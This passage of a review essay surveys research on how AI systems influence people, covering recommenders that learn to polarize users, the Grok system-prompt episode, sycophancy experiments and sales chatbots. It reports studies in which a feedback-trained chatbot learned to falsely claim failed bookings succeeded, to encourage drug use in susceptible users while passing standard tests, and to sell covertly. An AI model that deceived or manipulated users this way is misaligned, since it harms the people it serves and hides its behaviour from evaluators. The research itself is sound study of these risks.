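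The warned participants wrote more and argued back more. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's argument can answer it, but a writer who distrusts a suggestion still has to read it and may still take the next topic from it, which may be why the co-writing warnings failed. Those warnings may also have given people less reason to resist than a claim that the AI was working against their party. No experiment has yet tested the same warning in both settings.

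### The Grok episode

The researchers made Fisher's political chatbots and the writing assistant in the 2023 experiment by adding a few lines of hidden instructions to ordinary models. Companies give their chatbots similar instructions, called a system prompt, which they can change for every user at once.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white people. Velez and colleagues recount that it did so in conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had violated company policies by making an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, make it harder for employees to change them without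 review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

The change spread quickly because nobody had to retrain the model or write posts. It was also easy to spot because users who asked about unrelated topics, such as baseball, got answers about South African farmers and could share screenshots. The episode doesn't show that Grok persuaded them. The co-writing experiments suggest that a chatbot that slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa would be much harder to catch, but it would reach only the people who asked those questions.

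### Belief offloading

People have long stored information in notebooks and phones instead of memorizing it, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose that people can also let an AI system form their beliefs. They set three conditions for this: the person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the system wrote, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time and in other situations.

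Guingrich and colleagues argue that beliefs are connected, so a change in one can spread to others. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket, and he starts shopping there. Over time other people come to see him as posh, and he comes to see himself that way too, although his own values might have led him to the cheaper Aldi.

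This proposal is conceptual and presents no experiment. Its three conditions also seem too broad. Someone who checks a chatbot's argument carefully, finds it sound and lives by it for years would meet them all, yet she hasn't handed over her judgment. Existing experiments support parts of the idea. The co-writing studies show that a belief can depend on what a system wrote, and the social media effect that Velez and colleagues found lasted three weeks. But none of these experiments tracked whether a belief someone took from a chatbot's answer affected their behavior over months.

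### Faith in AI predictions

An AI system may affect a decision without giving any answer or advice, if people believe that it has predicted what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the system had predicted or how accurate it might be.

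| Choice | If Box B holds $3 | If Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the AI can predict her choice may treat that choice as a clue to what is in Box B, and so give up the dollar. In the first study, 41% of participants did this, compared with 26% when a random device had filled the box. In a larger study, the figures were 42% to 45% and 15%. Across the two studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although no AI had predicted anything.

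Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In the larger study, people guessed on average that it was right about 62% of the time. At that rate, even someone who treats her choice as a clue to the AI's prediction should expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. Taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when the AI's accuracy is above 67%. Those who left the dollar also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took it did. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people feel more bound than others to act as they expect themselves to.

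The effect weakened with experience but did not disappear. When the AI predicted "both boxes" five times in a row, fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, which made the AI look more accurate. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B, twice the rate with the random device.

Predictions from people have this effect too. In written scenarios about a job interview, a phone coupon and freelance work, 27% of choices followed the same pattern when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 37% when a human expert had and 11% when there was no prediction.

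## Training on clicks and approval: how systems can learn to influence people unasked

In most of the experiments with chatbots and writing assistants, researchers told the model which side to take. But a system can also learn to influence people when nobody wants it to. This can happen if its developers train it to get clicks or approval and it can get more by changing people.

### A two-step example

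Imagine a recommender that shows a user one item at a time. Her state, s, stands for everything about her that affects what she clicks, including her tastes and opinions. Seeing item a puts her in a new state, s′:

s′ = f(s, a)

The system gets a reward of 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected reward, r(s, a), is the probability that she clicks. A short-sighted system always chooses the item with the highest r(s, a). A far-sighted system chooses the items that maximize the discounted sum of future clicks:

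r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each click counts compared with the one before it.

Suppose the user clicks item A with a probability of 0.6 and item B with a probability of 0.4. Once she has seen B, she clicks B with a probability of 0.9, while her interest in A stays the same. If the system makes two recommendations and later clicks count fully (γ = 1), it can expect these clicks:

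| Items shown | First click | Second click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B, then B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The short-sighted system shows A twice, while the far-sighted one shows B twice, and the user ends up preferring B. Showing B gives up 0.2 expected clicks on the first recommendation to gain 0.3 on the second, so the system chooses it whenever γ is above two-thirds. Over ten recommendations, B would get 8.5 expected clicks and A would get 6. The more recommendations the system plans for, the more clicks it gains by changing the user's preference.

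Nobody told the far-sighted system to change her tastes, and it needs no information about them beyond her clicks. Trial and error is enough to find that users who see B early click more later. The system doesn't account for whether the change is good for her, so its calculation would be the same whether B was jazz or videos about a conspiracy theory.

A short-sighted system can change her too, but only by accident. If it shows her B once to test her response, she will then click B more often than A, and the system will keep showing B.

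### Simulated recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score in two ways. It can make better predictions, or it can change its users so that they are easier to predict. The second is an example of what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it receives. The system can cause this shift by changing people's interests or by driving some people away, for instance when inflammatory articles put off moderate readers. Only the first changes anyone's preferences, but both can show up as improved accuracy.

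Training a system to pursue only immediate reward seems an obvious safeguard. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth one point more. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

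They then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn at once and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, even though each one still learned only from immediate rewards. The selection process favored long-term results, since copies that happened to cooperate tended to score better later and so survived.

Something similar could happen at a company that never builds a far-sighted recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts a short-sighted system may end up selecting the versions that change users in profitable ways.

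Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and its simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. But the researchers had designed the readers so that seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic, so the simulation shows what training can do if people react this way but doesn't test whether they do. A possible fix is to move each learner between copies of its environment so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

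Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from rewards. They define "user tampering" as a recommender changing a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximize long-term engagement. To test for it, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect people's preferences. If the real system makes a recommendation that the imagined one wouldn't, it is exploiting user tampering.

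The simulated recommender offered a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, an assumption based on research into polarization on social media.

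With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom it couldn't polarize, got articles that suited their original tastes.

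The tampering earned only about as many clicks as a crude strategy that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source. But the system learned the polarizing strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training.

A company could try to predict such effects before it switches a recommender on. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They also scored how well the chosen items matched each user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

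| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but by showing people things that would have had no value to them at the start. For the last row, the researchers changed the system's goal so that the other two scores also counted. This kept users much closer to both baselines but cut engagement by about 30%, to less than the short-sighted system got. A platform whose revenue depends on engagement would have little commercial reason to adopt the changed goal.

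As in the other simulations, the researchers determined how users reacted. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which they expected a far-sighted system to act on its incentive to change users. Such work shows that training can produce systems that change people when doing so earns more reward, but it doesn't show how often that is the case with real users.

### Evidence from real platforms

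The two-step example describes a real feed only if seeing an item changes what people want later and the system has learned to show the item because of that effect.

There is some evidence that feeds change people's later behavior. In the experiment on X, the algorithmic feed led people to follow more conservative accounts. But X's ranking formula counts only predicted reactions to each post, which makes it closer to the short-sighted system. The experiment also provides no evidence that the feed promoted activists in order to change whom people follow.

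Evidence that real recommenders have learned such strategies is much weaker. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait in their feeds, which suggests that the recommenders had learned to favor these posts. But an angry post can get an immediate click without changing anyone's lasting preferences, and such posts may also spread because people write and share more of them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference change recommenders cause in practice.

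This kind of influence would be difficult to measure because outside researchers rarely have access to the models, and a company that found its own system manipulating people would have good reason to keep quiet. Even with full access, nobody could run Kasirzadeh and Evans's test exactly, since it requires training a second system on people whom recommendations don't affect.

According to the 2023 paper, YouTube, Meta and other companies appeared to be considering a move toward long-term goals and more powerful reinforcement learning. One original reason was to reduce clickbait, since people who regret a click may come back less often. But rewarding a system for what users do next month can also train it to change what they want by then.

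### Training chatbots on approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the two-step model, a reply then takes the place of the item and a thumbs-up takes the place of the click. But users rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that misleads them or changes their judgment can earn a thumbs-up immediately, even if the system doesn't optimize for later ratings.

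Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They used other language models to play the users, and repeatedly trained the model toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In a therapy setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to encourage them.

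Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for that. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users do so, and gave the chatbot background information that hinted at which users were gullible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the rest properly. Standard tests of sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A test that averages over ordinary questions is unlikely to catch behavior that depends on who is asking.

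Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect.

The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad replies, so the results don't show how common such replies are in commercial chatbots. But Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, but the raters were checking for correctness, which users giving a thumbs-up may not do.

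### What agreeable chatbots do to people

Ordinary sycophancy is a milder problem. Training on human ratings may contribute to it, but Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much comes from this training and how much from the text a model is first trained on.

Sycophancy is common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that took their side less readily. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted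 the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such reactions, each round of training could make the next model more agreeable.

Agreement from a chatbot can also make political opinions more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people. The first concerned gun control, and the second added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in opinion, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore stop flattering people and still make their views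 more extreme by presenting one-sided facts.

Sycophancy may affect people's confidence even when there is a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to finding the rule.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with someone else or what to expect from the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it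 would drive them further apart.

This seems to happen because a flattering chatbot still gives people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the convergence shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than those who decided without AI.

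These results are compatible with the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. Their study compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, which isolates the effect of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so their result also includes the benefit of its information. They report that the political experiments found no effect of standard models either. But few of the 30 decisions involve as much pride as a quarrel with a friend, so a chatbot's information may not outweigh its flattery when someone asks who was in the wrong.

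Discounting a chatbot's flattery may not fully protect people in long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that even they could become confident in something false. Users who suspected sycophancy became falsely confident much less often, but a sycophantic chatbot still increased their risk.

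The effects on reliance take longer to appear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Most discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. Participants generally still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

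People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have arisen because the less agreeable chatbot made people doubt themselves, rather than because the sycophantic one made them surer.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, which gives companies a commercial reason to build one. But this incentive may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no increase in sycophancy over time.

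### When unasked influence is manipulation

It is hard to tell whether a system is manipulating people when nobody instructed it to. "Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes looking at the system's incentives and intent, and at how covert and harmful its influence is.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. In the two-step example, only the far-sighted recommender has this incentive, although both recommenders can end up changing the user. An incentive alone isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

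In this scheme, a system has intent if its behavior makes sense as planning toward some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender fits this well, since showing left-wing users articles they rarely clicked makes sense only as preparation for later clicks. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot is harder to judge. When they had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the chatbot consistently gave harmful advice to the users who would reward it, so the pattern wasn't due to chance.

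Influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how a system is trying to change them. The booking chatbot was covert because users couldn't see that the booking had failed. Sycophancy is a mixed case, because people in the political experiments saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have taken the flattery into account. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and accepts it.

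The booking chatbot is the clearest case of manipulation, because it learned to mislead users to get better ratings and left them without a ticket. Everyday sycophancy probably has an incentive behind it and often goes unnoticed, but there is little evidence of planning. The harm it does depends on what people would have thought or done without the chatbot.

### Preferences that would have changed anyway

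People's preferences change all the time, so harm is hard to measure without knowing how someone's preferences would have changed on their own. If her initial preferences were the standard, a news feed would count as harmful whenever it taught her something.

In the two-step example, how much influence we attribute to the far-sighted system depends on the baseline. Compared with users' initial preferences, the system caused the whole change. Compared with a recommender that picked A or B at random, it caused less of it, because random picks would have shown B at least once to three-quarters of users, who would have come to prefer it anyway. Compared with a recommender that showed only A, the system again caused the whole change, since no user's preferences would have changed without it.

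The 2022 simulation used random recommendations to represent "natural" change, but they aren't neutral either. The 2023 paper notes that the alternative to a recommender could also be a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might become more polarized under any of these, and whether that is acceptable is a political judgment. Defining manipulation as all intentional influence would avoid that judgment, but the definition would also include a program that chooses math exercises to help students learn.

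Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. But the later answer comes from someone the system has already influenced. If click probabilities measure what the user in the example values, she would at first rate seeing A twice at 1.2 and B twice at 0.8. After the change, she would rate seeing B twice at 1.8 and might well be glad of the change.

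*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this conflict mathematically by letting the same event have a different value for a person before and after she changes. It compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

Krueger and colleagues try to avoid choosing a baseline by keeping the system from learning that it can earn more reward by changing people. People's preferences could still change in response to good arguments or evidence, and the system would have no incentive to prevent this. The system could also change their preferences for the worse by accident, because it can influence people without having an incentive to.

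## Purchases: how recommendations and chatbots affect what people buy

An online shop can easily count clicks on its recommendations, but the count doesn't show how many sales the recommendations caused. Someone buying winter gloves may see a hat under "Customers who bought this also bought" and click on it. If she already wanted a hat and would have searched for one, the recommendation saved her a few seconds but didn't change what she bought. Studies that only count clicks suggest that recommendations generate 10% to 30% of activity and revenue on shopping sites. These figures are almost certainly too high, because a good recommender picks products the customer is likely to want anyway.

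### How many clicks a recommendation causes

The gloves example comes from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015), which tried to measure the problem on Amazon. The study used browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share through a browser toolbar. About 30% of their visits to product pages came from clicks on recommendations.

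The researchers couldn't switch Amazon's recommendations off, so they looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level. A surge sends many extra people past the recommendations on that product's page. But it can also raise interest in the recommended products themselves. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, for instance, some viewers probably went looking for his older ones. So the researchers kept only surges during which the number of people reaching the recommended products directly, such as by searching, stayed roughly constant. They could then estimate how often seeing a recommendation causes a click:

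causal click rate = extra clicks on recommendations / extra visits to the page

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a celebrity wears the gloves on television:

| | Ordinary day | Day of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves | 100 | 600 |
| Clicks from the gloves to the hat | 12 | 27 |
| Direct visits to the hat | 40 | 40 |

The 500 extra visitors made 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes 3 clicks among the 100 visitors on an ordinary day. The shop counts 12, so the other 9 probably came from people who would have found the hat anyway.

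In the real data, Sharma and colleagues estimated a causal click rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on these recommendations would have happened without them. The estimate depends on visitors during the surge behaving like ordinary ones. If people who come to look at a celebrity's gloves are less interested in shopping, the true causal share is higher. The researchers also couldn't identify purchases from the records, so the result covers only what people looked at.

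### Switching personalization off

Researchers who run experiments don't need to find a lucky surge. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of 600,000 users for a month and hid them from the rest. Recommendations increased the number of pages people viewed by 5% to 9%. In another study, researchers estimated that personalized recommendations on a mobile game platform could have raised sales by up to 3.6% compared with having none.

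An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found a far larger effect. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, published in *Management Science*, describes how the company stopped using personal data to choose home-page recommendations for some of 555,800 customers, chosen at random. Those who lost personalized recommendations clicked on 75% fewer recommended products and spent 81% less than the control group, according to USC Marshall's article on the study (2023).

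The two results are hard to compare because the Latin American site removed its recommendations, whereas Alibaba replaced good ones with bad ones that still took up the home page. Customers can also work around bad recommendations. A companion study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, also covers 555,800 customers. It found that when people saw fewer recommendations in a category that interested them, they searched more in that category and used more specific words. Some of the lost home-page sales may therefore have moved to search, so the 81% shouldn't be read as the share of all Alibaba's sales that personalization creates.

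Netflix's recommendations affect viewing rather than purchases, since subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, but the data are unusually detailed. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Netflix, modeled the choices of two million users in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They compared a user's chance of watching a title Netflix had recommended to her with an average user's chance of watching it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42% came from targeting, because a recommendation increased viewing more among the people Netflix chose than it would have among average users.

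This estimate suggests that a recommender works partly by reaching people it can influence, as well as people who already want what it recommends. The researchers assumed that, among users with similar histories, differences in what Netflix recommended were as good as random. Their model's predictions matched fairly well (a correlation of 0.86) with the results of a randomized experiment that changed how prominently Netflix recommended different kinds of titles. They estimate that replacing the system with a list of popular titles would cut viewing by 12%, and replacing it with random recommendations would cut viewing by 16%.

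*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment that showed people some titles without recommending them, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of being reminded that a product exists. People consumed about 0.7% of the titles in the control group, 0.8% to 1.0% of those they were only shown, and 1.6% of those the system recommended. Most of the effect therefore came from the recommendation itself, perhaps because people took it as a sign that they would like the title.

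### Ratings that change what people like

Many systems also display a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether this number affects how much people like a program. Participants saw a system's rating for a television program, watched it and then rated it themselves. Their ratings moved toward the system's. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a number the person has already seen.

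Viewers' own ratings moved roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Seeing a number can produce anchoring even when the number is obviously meaningless, but people seem to have treated this rating partly as information.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, a later paper by the same group, found that randomly assigned song recommendations changed how much participants would pay for the songs. The anchor therefore affects what people are willing to pay as well as how they rate items.

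Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If the recommender predicts four stars and the viewer would otherwise have given three, she may give three and a half.

### Chatbots that sell

A shopping chatbot can increase sales by answering customers' questions. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments at a large international shopping platform. In one, 44,614 customers had a question before buying. Two-thirds of them got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, or about 27 cents per customer. More people bought something, but buyers didn't spend more each. Returns and customer ratings got no worse, so there is no sign that the chatbot persuaded people to buy things they regretted.

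Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with no help at all, so a human shop assistant might have done as well or better. The platform didn't share the conversations, so they can't tell how much the chatbot informed people and how much it persuaded them. The gains were smaller where AI replaced or added to something that already worked. Better translation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by about 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising titles had no detectable effect.

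In other experiments, researchers have told a chatbot to favor particular products. In Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, participants talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then chose between two products in an imaginary purchase. The researchers told the assistant to steer participants subtly toward one product, without lying, and varied which one. They estimated that about 36% of participants would have switched their choice if the assistant had favored the other product. About 39% didn't notice the steering, but it also worked on those who noticed.

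Nobody in that experiment was going to receive the product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* brought the task closer to real shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing that they could keep it. The software made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and the rest used one of five leading AI models, with these results:

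| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

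In the accuracy column, anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The effect was large only when the researchers told the chatbot to sell. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the selling chatbot had a persuasion rate of 47%. That is about four times the rate for Fox News in presidential voting, although most people care much less about which book they choose than which president. The five models were about equally persuasive.

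The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and undersold the others, either by attaching warnings to them or by giving them short, flat descriptions. Both ways of underselling predicted participants' choices better than any kind of praise did. On average, a sponsored book got 67 more words than the others. The chatbots rarely made things up. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the experiment doesn't prove that underselling caused the choices. If it did, shoppers could protect themselves simply by making the chatbot treat every product alike. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in 12 models.

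After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But most participants preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which also suggests that the choice didn't matter much to them. Steering them should therefore be easier than steering someone who is choosing between two cars.

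When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those the chatbots had tried to persuade, but hardly changed in the search group. People seem to resent biased advice from a chatbot more than biased search results, though most still kept the book they had chosen.

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence against labels, because the figures are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, and the researchers tested the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different participants. Still, more than half of those who had seen the labels chose a sponsored book. Labels show that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot is playing down the alternatives. More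 explicit disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on policy issues in which telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and quoting its instructions, made it less persuasive.

None of these experiments included a human salesperson, so they don't show whether chatbots sell better than people do. A bookseller on commission could also praise one book and show little interest in another, perhaps more effectively. The experiments do show that a chatbot with a sales goal is far more effective than the usual practice of putting paid products at the top of a list.

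### Advertising in chatbots now

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then, though only some of them see ads.

OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes how ads are chosen and shown. Ads appear for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. A labeled ad normally appears below an answer, and OpenAI is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Software separate from the chatbot chooses the ad using the current conversation, the ad's text and the advertiser's targeting choices. If the user allows personalization,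 the software can also use her past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories about her. When several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first. OpenAI doesn't accept political ads or place ads next to conversations about politics or health.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't alter them. If so, ChatGPT with ads is much more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment than the persuasive one. Outsiders would find this hard to check because auditing such a system requires access to its instructions and records, as Salvi and colleagues point out. But their experiment measured what a company could do with a chatbot and provides no evidence that OpenAI is doing it.

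In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", a newer format that comes closer to the persuasive version. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business. She has chosen to talk to a seller, so the influence is less covert. But the book experiment suggests that knowing about the sponsorship wouldn't protect her much.

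Google also shows ads alongside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. It extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by December 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table*.

Advertisers face the same counting problem as Amazon. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than for each one attributed to paid search ads. Attribution credits an ad with a sale that follows it, but someone who asks a chatbot how to lose weight may have been about to join WeightWatchers anyway. OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments that compare geographic areas, which could show how many sales the ads cause. One of these companies has reported a statistically significant rise in sales for Dose, a wellness brand, with 67% of the extra purchases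 coming from new customers.

### Whether recommendations favor best-sellers

Recommendations could also change which products succeed. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how they could make popular products more popular. A system that learns from past sales has little data on products that few people have bought, so it tends to recommend the ones that already sell well. Some people had hoped that recommendations would instead help buyers find obscure products, often called the "long tail" because each sells little but there are many of them.

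They also showed that each person's purchases can become more varied while sales across the whole market become less varied. Suppose ten customers each buy a different book, and a recommender then leads all ten to buy the same thriller. Each customer now owns two books instead of one, but the thriller accounts for half of all sales.

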